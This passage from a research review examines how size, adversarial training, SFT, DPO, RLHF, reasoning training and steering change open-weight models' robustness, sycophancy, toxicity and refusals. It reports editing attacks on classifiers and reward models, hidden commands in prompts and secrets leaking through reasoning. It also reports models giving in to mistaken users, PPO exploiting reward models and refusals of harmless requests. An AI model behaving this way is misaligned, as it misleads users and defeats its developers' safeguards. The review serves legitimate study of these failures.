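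Howe and colleagues then trained the models to resist attacks, a method called adversarial training. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 of the altered examples to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of altered and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size, which increasing size alone had not reliably done.

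Larger models needed fewer rounds of this training to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation overall because each round required more. They also kept more of their protection when the attack changed moderately, but the protection did not transfer reliably to a very different attack at any model size.

One of the tests used Qwen2.5-Instruct chat models instead of classifiers and counted only harmful requests that a model had refused before the attack. Here robustness rose steadily with size. Howe and colleagues suggest that the models' safety training explains the difference, since larger models learn more from each example of an attack. That would fit the contrast between base and chat models in the broader comparisons, where Mo and colleagues found larger base models easier to mislead. But this test covered one model family and one set of requests, and the Huawei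 team found no general link between size and safety when it took each model's worst result over several attacks.

### The cost of an attack

Attacks succeed more often with more computation, so a test that limits computation can overstate how well a defence works. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked a small model that finds relevant passages for a search query. In a limited search, the attack succeeded 72% of the time against the ordinary version and 9% of the time against a version trained to resist it. When the search could try up to 16 times as many edits, the rates rose to nearly 100% and 78%.

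Compute-aware measurement records how much computation an attack needs as well as how often it succeeds. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) applied it to Qwen2.5-Instruct models of 0.5B, 3B and 7B, using harmful requests from HarmBench. It reports that larger models took more computation to attack but were not necessarily correspondingly more robust.

These two results are compatible because every step of an automated attack involves running the model. A 7B model needs roughly 14 times as much computation per token as a 0.5B one, so if 100 steps break both, breaking the larger one takes about 14 times as much computation. Howe and colleagues found a similar pattern in their Qwen2.5 classifiers, where attacks needed similar numbers of steps at every model size. Attacks on larger Pythia models did need more steps. The extra computation may deter an attacker with little hardware, but people who download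 an open-weight model can run it as often as their hardware allows, with no provider to notice or block them.

Howe and colleagues also compared the attacker's costs with the defender's. On a chart with logarithmic scales, the relation between the two was roughly a straight line, which corresponds to

$$A = k\,D^{\,s}$$

where $D$ is the computation that the defender spends on adversarial training, $A$ is the computation that the attacker needs for a 2% success rate, $s$ is the slope of the line and $k$ is a constant for each model. For every Pythia model on the spam task, $s$ was below 1. If $s$ were 0.5, a defender who doubled $D$ would raise $A$ by a factor of only $2^{0.5}\approx 1.41$. An attacker who also doubled spending would then have more than enough to keep up.

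The same amount of adversarial training made larger models harder to attack than smaller ones. If this trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more effort than defending it. This is an extrapolation from models of up to 12 billion parameters, and both attackers and defenders could change their methods. The advantage also applies only to adversarially trained models, so users can't tell from parameter count alone whether a model has it.

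### Reward models

RLHF training acts somewhat like an attack on the reward model, because PPO can exploit its weaknesses instead of improving the answers. A fragile reward model could therefore undermine the alignment of the chat model trained with it.

Tamber and colleagues tested three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, strong reward models that, to their knowledge, had no adversarial training. They took answers that the models had correctly scored below a better answer and automatically edited each one until it scored higher than the better answer or reached 512 edits. The 3B model was the most robust. Three editing attacks succeeded against it 57% to 90% of the time, compared with 86% to 95% for the 1B model and 84% to 94% for the 8B model. Each attack also needed more edits on average against the 3B model than against the other two.

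A separate test measured how often inserting irrelevant sentences into good answers raised their scores. This was rare but became more common with model size, rising from 0.5% at 1B to 2.0% at 8B. The models aren't perfectly matched, because the 8B model comes from Llama 3.1 and the two smaller ones from Llama 3.2. Still, the 8B model's results rule out a general rule that larger reward models are more robust.

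Differences in training data may matter as much as size. Tamber and colleagues trained a reward model from the same 3B chat model that Skywork used, but on a much smaller set of preferences and at first without adversarial training. The simplest editing attack succeeded against it 93% of the time, compared with 57% for Skywork's 3B model, although the two tests may have used different prompts. Adding several kinds of adversarial training lowered the rate to 63%.

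### A proof that bigger is safer

A theoretical argument points the other way. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. They derived a limit on how large its errors can become when the tasks shift away from those expected:

$$\mathcal{R}_\rho \;\le\; \mathcal{L} + \frac{C_1\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{m}}\,\rho + \frac{C_2}{\sqrt{N}}\,\rho^2 + \varepsilon_N$$

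$\mathcal{R}_\rho$ is the expected error under the worst possible shift of size $\rho$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the expected error without a shift. $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt, and $d$ is the number of input variables in the task. $m$ is the width of an attention head, a component that a transformer uses to relate tokens to each other. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants, and $\varepsilon_N$ is a remainder that becomes small when $N$ is large.

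A larger $m$ shrinks the second term, so the model can tolerate a larger shift for the same increase in error. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tolerable shift grows with $\sqrt{m}$, which would let a head four times as wide tolerate twice the shift. But the third term doesn't contain $m$, so it limits the guaranteed shift however wide the heads are. With their value of $C_2=0.5$, 16 examples and an allowed increase in error of 0.5, that limit is 2. The square-root rule can therefore hold only while the second term is larger than the third.

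The theorem applies to a model with a single layer and a simplified, linear form of attention. Its tasks are linear regressions, in which it predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs, with normally distributed weights and noise. The proof also assumes that pretraining found the best possible parameters. Open-weight language models meet none of these conditions. They have dozens of layers, use non-linear attention and work with language. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that treating in-context learning as a form of regression is the step most likely to fail in real models.

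The link to size is also weaker than the title suggests, because the proof assumes how a model's sensitivity changes with $m$. The lemma cited to support this assumption bounds sensitivity in terms of the number of examples and the noise in them, and doesn't include $m$.

Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 pretrained models from five families, with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. Each model had to classify text as safe or unsafe after seeing a few labelled examples, some with the wrong label. Its tolerance was the largest share of wrong labels at which it still got more than 70% of its answers right. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Instruct:

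| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head width | 64 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| Layers | 24 | 28 | 36 | 28 |
| Tolerance with 4 examples | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Tolerance with 8 examples | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

The 3B model is slightly ahead of the 7B model with four examples and further ahead with eight. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the 3B model's extra layers, which they treat as additional capacity, but the theorem covers only one layer. Head width does double from the 0.5B to the 1.5B model, for which the square-root rule predicts a 41% increase in tolerance, but the measured increases are 8% and 16%. The paper also reports a nearly perfect power-law fit between parameter count and tolerance ($R^2=0.999$), but this fit leaves out the 7B model. Fitting the three remaining values in the four-example row gives an $R^2$ of only about 0.77.

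Tolerance also shows no steady trend with size in two other families. In Cerebras-GPT, it rises to 0.30 at 590M parameters and falls to 0.20 at 1.3B. In Pythia, it is 0.31 at 1.4B and 0.22 at 6.9B, partly because the larger model was right only 71% of the time even with correct labels. A model that scores below 70% with correct labels has almost no tolerance by definition, which helps explain the strong correlation between accuracy and tolerance across the 21 models ($r=0.90$).

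A tolerance of 0.60 is hard to reconcile with the theory. A model with that tolerance still answered correctly when most of its examples were wrong, so it was probably using what it already knew about safe and unsafe text instead of learning from the examples. Ignoring bad examples is useful, but the theorem describes a different ability. It is also unclear how values above 0.5 arose, since the paper gives the tested range as 0 to 0.5.

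### When following instructions helps an attacker

Larger models generally follow instructions better, which can help either the developer or an attacker. If a developer tells a model to summarise a document and ignore any commands inside it, a more capable model is more likely to do so. But if it fails to ignore a hidden command, it is also more likely to carry it out competently, while a weaker model might misunderstand it.

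Let $a$ be the probability that the model applies the developer's rule and $b$ the probability that it carries out the hidden command when it doesn't. The attack then succeeds with probability $(1-a)\,b$. These invented figures show how the balance can tip:

| | $a$ | $b$ | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Large model, rule-following improves a lot | 80% | 90% | 18% |
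| Large model, rule-following improves a little | 60% | 90% | 36% |

Both large models follow instructions better than the small one, but only one of them is safer. Safety depends on whether training has taught the model which instructions take priority.

The wrong-label test shows the same tension on a small scale. With four examples, instruction tuning raised the tolerance of Qwen2.5 0.5B from zero to 0.37, because the base model could hardly do the task. At 1.5B, tuning lowered tolerance from 0.53 to 0.40, perhaps because the tuned model gave more weight to the misleading examples. At 3B, it made no difference.

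### Longer reasoning

A model can also use more computation by writing out more reasoning before it answers. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested this on 12 open reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, including models from the DeepSeek R1, Qwen and Phi series. They limited the reasoning to between 100 and 16,000 tokens, making a model answer when it reached the limit and prompting it to continue when it stopped early.

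Longer reasoning helped most models ignore commands hidden in their input and keep a secret that the developer had put in the prompt. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen series, ignored hidden commands about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and 75% with 16,000. Its success at keeping secrets rose from about 60% to 80%. The prompts contained explicit rules about what to ignore or protect, and Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to the extra opportunity to notice and apply them. Part of the gain may arise because a model trained to reason at length works poorly when cut off after 100 tokens.

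Longer reasoning made little difference for openly harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every limit on reasoning length. Wu and colleagues suggest that such requests are often ambiguous, so more reasoning doesn't settle whether to refuse.

These results cover only the models' final answers. When Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning text instead, robustness fell as the reasoning grew longer. R1-Qwen-14B's robustness score on hidden commands dropped from about 90% to below 20%. On harmful requests, the reasoning models' scores fell by 20% to 40%.

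They explain the decline with the same arithmetic that favours a persistent attacker. If every token of reasoning has at least a probability $p$ of revealing something it shouldn't, then a chain of $L$ tokens does so with probability at least $1-(1-p)^L$. At $p=0.01\%$, this lower bound is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In real reasoning, the risk per token need not be constant, since a model may write nothing harmful once its reasoning has settled on a refusal.

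How much this matters depends on who can read the reasoning and what the attacker wants. A secret that appears only in the reasoning has still leaked if the attacker can read it, but a hidden command that the model considers and then rejects may do no harm. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its reasoning, while a company that builds a service on one can hide the reasoning from customers. Even then, a model that can use tools while it reasons may act on a hidden command before it writes its answer.

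## What do instruction tuning, RLHF and DPO each change?

In most of the comparisons so far, "aligned" has meant everything a developer did after pretraining. If a chat model beats its base version on a test, the gain could come from instruction tuning, preference training or both. To separate their effects, researchers need to test a copy of the model from every stage.

Li and colleagues made such copies in 2024 from four base models: Pythia at 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama 7B. They used about 100,000 examples from Anthropic's dataset for teaching helpfulness and harmlessness, each with a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. In the SFT stage, the models learned to imitate the preferred answers. Starting from each SFT model, the researchers then ran PPO and DPO separately, both using the comparisons between answers. The reward model for PPO picked the preferred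 answer in 69% of pairs not used in its training.

These are the results averaged over the four models. Li and colleagues also tested moral judgement and privacy, which help to explain the other scores:

| | Before post-training | After PPO or DPO | Where the change came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | – | Little net change | Slight rise at SFT, slight fall after |
| Agreement with stereotypes | Under 0.4 | Over 0.8 | Mostly SFT |
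| TruthfulQA accuracy | – | 25% lower | Mostly SFT |
| Moral wrongs missed | 56.8% | 38.3% (PPO), 40.3% (DPO) | SFT, then PPO or DPO |
| Privacy leaks | – | 12% higher | Mostly PPO and DPO |

The models' scores improved for recognising wrongdoing, and fell or stayed the same on everything else. PPO and DPO had similar effects on most scores, so the choice between them mattered less than the SFT stage they shared.

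The study is less useful for comparing model sizes. At the SFT stage, the two largest models had a learning rate (which sets how far each training step moves the parameters) 50 times lower than the smallest model's. The lower learning rate, rather than size, could therefore explain any difference between the two largest models and the smallest.

### Why toxicity barely changed

The training data probably explain the toxicity result. Li and colleagues scored the answers with Perspective API and found that 5.7% of the preferred answers were highly toxic (scoring above 0.5), compared with 8.6% of the rejected answers. SFT uses only the preferred answers, so about one example in 18 taught the models to write something toxic. PPO and DPO use the comparisons, and in most pairs the rejected answer is more toxic, which pushes toxicity back down.

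However, that push is weak. If high toxicity occurred independently in the two answers, exactly one would be highly toxic in about 13% of pairs, and the highly toxic answer would be preferred in 39% of those pairs. Two answers to the same prompt are probably similar, so even fewer pairs would contrast a highly toxic answer with one that isn't.

Some of the fall after SFT may also come from how the test works. It counts the most toxic of five continuations, and five similar continuations tend to have a lower maximum than five varied ones, even if their average toxicity is the same. Post-training made the models' text more predictable. For Llama 7B, perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each step) fell from 6.38 to 6.10 after SFT and 5.72 after PPO.

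### Better ethics, or more "yes"?

The bias and ethics scores both come from yes-or-no questions. Each bias prompt asks whether the model agrees with a stereotype, so "yes" is always the biased answer. Each ethics prompt asks whether an action is morally wrong, and all 983 actions are wrong, so "yes" is always the correct answer.

Suppose a model says "yes" with probability $p$ whatever the question. Its expected scores are

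$$\text{bias}=p,\qquad \text{missed wrongs}=1-p$$

If training raises $p$ from 0.4 to 0.6, the bias score rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and the share of wrongs the model misses falls from 60% to 40%. The model then appears more prejudiced and more moral, although it has learned nothing about stereotypes or ethics.

The actual share of wrongs that the models missed fell from 56.8% to about 39%. A drift towards "yes" could explain all of this improvement in ethics, but less than half of the rise in bias, which was more than 0.4. A model that ignored the question also couldn't produce both final scores. If it agreed with over 80% of the stereotypes, it would miss under 20% of the wrongs, but the trained models missed about 39%.

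This explanation is an inference from the prompts and the average scores. To test it, a researcher could add harmless actions to the ethics questions and calculate

$$d=P(\text{yes}\mid\text{wrong action})-P(\text{yes}\mid\text{harmless action})$$

A model that says "yes" regardless of content has $d = 0$ at every value of $p$. If $d$ rose after training, the model would have become better at telling right from wrong.

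The reported 25% drop in truthfulness is relative, so its significance depends on the models' starting scores. Random guessing scores 20% to 25% on this test. A model that started at 60% would fall to 45%, still far above chance, but one that started at 32% would fall to 24%, no better than guessing. These models probably started low, since Llama 2 7B Chat, a newer model, got only 31.5% right on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA in tests by Si and colleagues.

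A drop from 32% to 24% would be too large to dismiss as sampling noise, because the standard error of a score near 30% on 817 questions is only about 1.6 points. But a model can score lower without knowing less. Li and colleagues asked the models to repeat the text of the correct option, and the smallest base model failed to repeat any of the options 8% of the time. Training on conversations may have made such failures more common. Even an answer in the right form can be hard to score. In an example from the paper, the model gives the number of one option with the text of another.

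### Sycophancy

Li and colleagues suggest that the models agreed with more stereotypes because they had learned to agree with users, a tendency known as sycophancy. Preference training could plausibly teach this. People who compare two answers may prefer the one that agrees with them, even if it is wrong. A reward model trained on their choices would then give agreement a small bonus, which further training can magnify. Under the objective that PPO and DPO share, a bonus of $\Delta$ changes the odds of agreeing to

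$$\text{odds}_{\text{after}}=\text{odds}_{\text{before}}\times e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

if the two kinds of answer otherwise earn the same reward. As before, $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Take a model that gives in to mistaken users 12% of the time. With $\Delta=0.1$ and $\beta=0.1$, it would end up giving in 27% of the time, and with $\beta=0.05$, 50% of the time.

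This mechanism does not fit the timing in the 2024 study very well, because most of the rise in stereotype agreement came during SFT, before the models saw any comparisons. The models could still have learned to agree with stereotypes from the examples of preferred answers.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traced sycophancy to the preference-training stage. The experiment used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. It challenged each answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that research had proved it wrong, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. Olmo 3 7B switched 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. The later reinforcement learning stage made little difference.

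Yet Olmo 3's preference data contained almost no examples of this behaviour. Only 4% of the pairs came from conversations with more than one turn, and a user corrected a fact in just 11 pairs. The data didn't reward agreement in general either. An AI judge found that 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with the user's stance. When only one answer in a pair accepted a user's false claim, that answer was preferred just 10.6% of the time.

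The difference came from the models that wrote the answers. In nearly half of the pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. Olmo's developers expected their model to learn from the gap in quality, but the larger Qwen model also gives in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. DPO trains a model towards any trait that distinguishes the model behind the preferred answers from the model behind the rejected ones, even if no single answer shows that trait.

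Blank and colleagues tested this by training 15 versions of the model on answers from different pairs of writers. Sycophancy in the trained model tended to rise with

$$\ln\frac{s_{\text{preferred}}}{s_{\text{rejected}}}$$

Each $s$ is how often a writer gives in to mistaken users, with the writer of the preferred answers in the numerator and the writer of the rejected ones in the denominator. This ratio explained 76% of the variation between versions. With the original labels on the Qwen pairs, the trained model gave in 35% of the time, but when the labels were swapped so that it learned to prefer the small model's answers, it gave in only 0.6% of the time. Swapping the labels isn't a practical remedy, since the small model's answers are generally worse.

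When Blank and colleagues removed 60,000 suspicious pairs using a method that had worked for a different problem, sycophancy did not fall. A random sample of about 75,000 pairs was enough to reproduce the full effect. Li and colleagues, however, had estimated that a small number of examples caused most of the change in truthfulness during SFT in Pythia 6.9B, which suggests that developers could find and delete harmful data.

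Six related methods that, like DPO, learn from both good and bad examples produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO did. SFT on the preferred answers alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO.

DPO doesn't always increase sycophancy. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, built on Llama 3.1 base models with the same sequence of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The 8B model became slightly less sycophantic at the DPO stage. For that stage, a GPT model had judged answers from a pool of models, so the preferred answers didn't all come from one model. When Blank and colleagues repeated the DPO stage with new answers from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled. They trained only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and used only factual questions with short answers,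 so the effect could differ in larger models or ordinary conversations.

### Newer models with safety data

Researchers can also use Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 to check whether the rest of the 2024 pattern holds in models with newer training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows Olmo 3's recipe, shows that both SFT and DPO used safety examples. It lists 10,957 SFT examples and 2,203 preference pairs from one safety dataset, CoCoNot.

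*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B on 436 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate. An AI judge decided whether each final answer gave substantial help. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured how well Olmo 3 distinguishes sound descriptions of a source's methods from incoherent ones. A score near zero means that it hardly distinguishes them.

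| | Better if | Base | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench (%) | lower | 39.0 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, unsafe answers, AILuminate (%) | lower | 35.4 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 9.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think, unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench (%) | lower | 39.0 | 8.9 | 12.2 | 7.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think, unsafe answers, AILuminate (%) | lower | 35.4 | 13.8 | 18.2 | 15.3 |
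| Tülu 3 405B, average of six safety tests | higher | – | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, sycophancy (%) | lower | – | 12 | 32 | about 32 |
| Olmo 3, judging a source's methods | higher | – | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

SFT accounts for nearly all of the safety gain in Olmo 3. The Instruct model goes through two rounds of SFT, the first of which it shares with the Think model. Its unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench fell from 39.0% to 8.9% in the first round and to 3.0% in the second.

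DPO makes the results worse in every row, and reinforcement learning then recovers some or all of the loss in most rows. The smaller changes could be noise, since two runs of the same Instruct SFT checkpoint gave 3.0% and 3.9% on SORRY-Bench, and 4.8% and 5.4% on AILuminate. The increases after DPO are larger than those differences, and there was also an increase with SORRY-Bench's own judge, from 14.2% to 24.9%.

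DPO may make a model more helpful but slightly less safe. In Tülu 3 405B, the safety score fell by 2 points during DPO, while the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 30.4% to 49.8%. The win rate measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a rival's. If the preference pairs mostly reward full and useful answers, the model may also become more willing to answer borderline requests. Developers could miss a drop in safety if they tune DPO on general performance alone. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes the same three stages for Olmo 2, compares learning rates for DPO using an average that leaves out safety.

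The evidence on truthfulness is more encouraging than it was in 2024. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports that DPO increased the number of supported claims Olmo 3 7B made and the number of questions it refused. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of its claims that were supported. However, a version trained from the same base model with SFT alone had a higher share of supported claims than any official checkpoint. Its training answers were designed to match the base model's existing knowledge, so the choice of examples apparently improved this share as much as the extra stages did.

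Post-training hardly helped Olmo 3 recognise fabricated statistics. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, its score for this was 0.02 after SFT, 0.02 after DPO and 0.06 after the last round of reinforcement learning.

The 2024 pattern therefore only partly holds. SFT still has a large effect, but in Olmo 3 it greatly improves safety, and the later stages seem to help factual accuracy. Added safety data can't fully explain the difference, because Anthropic's dataset also included conversations about harmlessness. The quality of the examples probably matters too. The newer tests don't cover agreement with stereotypes, so that 2024 result may still apply.

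Reinforcement learning without the earlier stages has no consistent effect on safety. The Olmo 3 RL-Zero models all start from the same 7B base model, but they practise different tasks:

| RL-Zero version | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench (%) |
|---|---|
| Instruction following | 10.3 |
| Mixed tasks | 20.2 |
| Code | 25.7 |
| Mathematics | 35.1 |
| General | 55.7 |

The base model's rate was 39.0%, so of two models with the same label, one is much safer than the base and the other is considerably less safe.

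The final Tülu 3 models also allow a comparison between the effects of post-training and size. Meta built its own Llama 3.1 Instruct models from the same base models as Tülu 3. Higher scores are better on both tests:

| | TruthfulQA, 8B | TruthfulQA, 70B | Safety, 8B | Safety, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 55.0 | 67.6 | 85.5 | 88.3 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 55.1 | 66.8 | 75.2 | 76.5 |

Different teams post-trained Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tülu 3, but in both cases the 70B model scores about 12 points higher on truthfulness than the 8B model and only 1 to 3 points higher on safety. At a fixed size, Tülu 3 scores 10 to 12 points higher on safety than Llama 3.1 Instruct, with almost no difference in truthfulness. Tülu 3's safety lead may come partly from tuning to the test, because Lambert and colleagues used these safety scores to guide development and did not hold out a separate safety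 test.

### Steering a model without training it

People who download an open-weight model can also change its behaviour without further training. Si and colleagues compared three kinds of method on four chat models. The simplest is to add instructions to the prompt, such as a reminder to be safe and accurate.

Activation steering changes the model's internal activity instead. The user collects examples of wanted behaviour, $\mathcal{P}$, and unwanted behaviour, $\mathcal{N}$, and computes the difference between their average activations:

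$$v=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{P}}h(x)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{N}}h(x),\qquad h'=h+\alpha v$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation at a chosen layer for example $x$, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly to push the model in the direction $v$ as it generates text.

Contrastive decoding works on the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. A method called ROSE runs the model a second time with a prompt that invites bad behaviour, then subtracts those scores from the normal ones:

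$$z'=z-\lambda z_{\text{ref}}$$

where $z$ is the normal score of a token, $z_{\text{ref}}$ is its score under the bad prompt and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Tokens that the bad prompt makes more likely lose the most.

These are some of the results for Mistral 7B Instruct. The first four columns are percentages. Higher is better except for refusals of harmless requests, and an AI judge scored answer quality out of 10:

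| | Refuses harmful requests | TruthfulQA | BBQ (bias) | Refuses harmless requests | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 67.5 | 48.7 | 86.7 | 9 | 8.2 |
| Standard safety prompt | 90.0 | 50.4 | 76.8 | 23 | 7.8 |
| SAGE (prompt) | 100 | 45.4 | 61.6 | 100 | 9.1 |
| Steering on sycophancy | 79.0 | 47.6 | 68.7 | 18 | 1.7 |
| Editing activity to reduce bias | 51.0 | 41.9 | 89.3 | 4 | 5.1 |
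| ROSE | 82.5 | 56.1 | 67.7 | 12 | 7.2 |

Each method in the table improved at least one score and made others worse. The edit that reduced bias also made the model refuse fewer harmful requests, while the safety prompt led to more refusals of both kinds and more biased answers. ROSE improved truthfulness the most, but on Llama 2 7B Chat it increased the time to write an answer from 8.6 to 19.3 seconds.

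The SAGE results are hard to accept as reported, because a model that refused every harmless request seems unlikely to earn the highest score for answer quality. SAGE asks the model to judge a request's safety before answering, and Si and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases typical of them. Some of the "refusals" may therefore be safety judgements followed by a normal answer.

Safety prompts may lower larger models' scores less. In Llama 3.1, the standard safety prompt lowered the 8B model's BBQ score by 10 points and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 17. The 70B model's scores fell by only 2 and 8 points. But a method that is safe at one size can fail badly at another. An internal edit meant to improve truthfulness hardly changed the 8B model, but it lowered the 70B model's answer quality from 9.0 to 1.0 and stopped it from refusing any of the harmful requests.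 Si and colleagues conclude that such edits need tuning for each model.

Combining methods didn't remove the trade-offs. Si and colleagues tried eight combinations on Llama 2 7B Chat, and none improved safety, truthfulness and bias all at once. The one they considered best overall raised the TruthfulQA score from 31.5% to 33.7% and refusals of harmful requests from 98.5% to 100%. But it lowered the score on BBQ, a bias benchmark, from 46.1% to 42.9% and raised refusals of harmless requests from 40% to 83%.

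## What happens when an aligned model is trained further or compressed?

A developer's published scores apply to one exact set of weights. Many of the models people download are copies that someone has trained further for mathematics or coding, or compressed to run on a smaller computer. A copy often keeps part of the original's name and the same parameter count, so someone who judges models by size and alignment method would expect it to behave like the original.

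Reasoning training is a good test of that expectation because developers usually judge it by how many more problems the model solves, and they may not notice if the model also becomes more toxic or stops refusing harmful requests.

### Three ways to make a reasoning model

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared open-weight reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with instruction-tuned models of the same sizes, and grouped the reasoning models by how developers had made them.

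The SFT group consists of the s1.1 models, which learned to imitate written-out solutions. The distillation group consists of models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its much larger R1. Distillation of this kind normally uses the same loss as SFT, so the two labels reflect the source of the example answers more than the training method.

The third group went through reinforcement learning with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) or a variant of it. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same problem, each answer $i$ receives a reward $R_i$, and training compares that reward with the rest of the group:

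$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage $\hat{A}_i$ more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of four answers are correct and get a reward of 1, and the other two get 0, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the correct answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. When the reward covers only correctness, a correct answer gets the same reward whether it is polite or insulting.

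The toxicity test uses 1,200 toxic sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts. Its score is a plain average from Perspective API, not the expected maximum. "Neutral" in the table describes the system prompt, which is the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's text. The sentence openings are toxic in every case. For stereotyping, another language model judged whether each response endorsed a stereotype. These are the averages for each group, in percentages:

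| | Instruction-tuned | SFT | GRPO | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instruction | 17.72 | 41.93 | 31.37 | 20.28 |
| Toxicity, told not to be toxic | 13.46 | 40.89 | 20.89 | 13.77 |
| Stereotyping, neutral instruction | 4.91 | 4.46 | 14.40 | 10.50 |
| Stereotyping, hostile instruction | 1.82 | 6.85 | 11.15 | 8.75 |
| Refusals of neutral ethics questions | 0.52 | 82.73 | 15.77 | 32.00 |

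These figures support Kini and colleagues' conclusion that SFT worsens toxicity the most and GRPO worsens stereotyping the most. An instruction to avoid toxic text also had little effect on the SFT models.

### Comparing each model with its own counterpart

The first column is an average over all the instruction-tuned models, but each group of reasoning models contains different sizes. Their individual toxicity scores under the neutral instruction give a different picture:

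| | Instruction-tuned | SFT | GRPO | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11.9 | 40.4 | 23.6 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 8.6 | – | 35.7 and 34.9 | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.6 | 41.2 | – | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | – | – | 19.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27.4 | 44.3 | – | 22.4 |

On average, the GRPO models were 21.7 points more toxic than their own counterparts, the SFT models 18.0 points and the distilled models 0.3 points. GRPO looks milder than SFT in the group averages only because two of the three GRPO models are 4B models, whose counterpart already had one of the lowest scores.

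The distilled models also showed large changes in both directions, even though the average change was tiny. Toxicity rose by more than 11 points in the 1.5B and Llama models, fell by 17 in the 7B model and fell by 5 in the 14B one. We therefore can't predict from distillation alone whether a model is more or less toxic than the instruction-tuned model of the same size.

The GRPO result at 1.5B is weak evidence that GRPO raises toxicity, because the distilled 1.5B model scored 23.3 without it. Kini and colleagues conclude that GRPO itself has this effect, whatever the subject, because a second model of that size, trained on code instead of mathematics, scored 23.9. A simpler explanation is that the toxicity came from the distilled model, which the developers of DeepScaleR, the mathematics model, used as their starting point. If so, reinforcement learning added almost nothing to the toxicity.

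Many of the distilled models have a similar problem, because they were not made from the instruction-tuned model. Li and colleagues at Huawei point out that DeepSeek made its distilled 14B model from a base version of Qwen2.5, which had never been through instruction tuning. The distilled model therefore never had the safety training of Qwen2.5 14B Instruct to lose. Comparing the two can still help someone choose between them, but it measures the difference between two kinds of post-training, not how much distillation damaged earlier safety training.

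The rise in the group averages for stereotyping, from 4.91% to 14.40% and 10.50%, comes almost entirely from two closely related small models. Under the neutral instruction, the instruction-tuned 1.5B model and its SFT version each gave stereotyped responses 16% of the time, while the distilled version did so 39% of the time and DeepScaleR 43%. No reasoning model of 3 billion parameters or more exceeded 2%.

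When the hostile instruction named no particular group of people, stereotyping rose in all 11 pairs of models, although by a point or less in some. Results were mixed when the instruction named a group. The distilled Llama model, for example, gave stereotyped responses 22% of the time, compared with 79% for its instruction-tuned counterpart.

### Refusals that may not be refusals

The SFT models were not consistently cautious. They refused 82.73% of ethics questions, which ask only whether an ordinary action is wrong and give no good reason to refuse. But they also wrote the most toxic text, and even after being shown three examples of declining to reveal personal details, they revealed them in 82.72% of cases, compared with 22.36% for the instruction-tuned models.

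Some of the refusals may be failures to answer in the required form. The 1.5B SFT model refused every neutral ethics question when given no examples and none when given five, so it was probably not refusing on moral grounds. This explanation may not cover the 7B and 14B versions, which refused more often with examples than without.

Refusals also affect the accuracy scores. Average accuracy on the ethics questions fell from 59.14% to 25.72% after SFT, but that figure counts only answered questions and leaves out the 1.5B model, which answered none.

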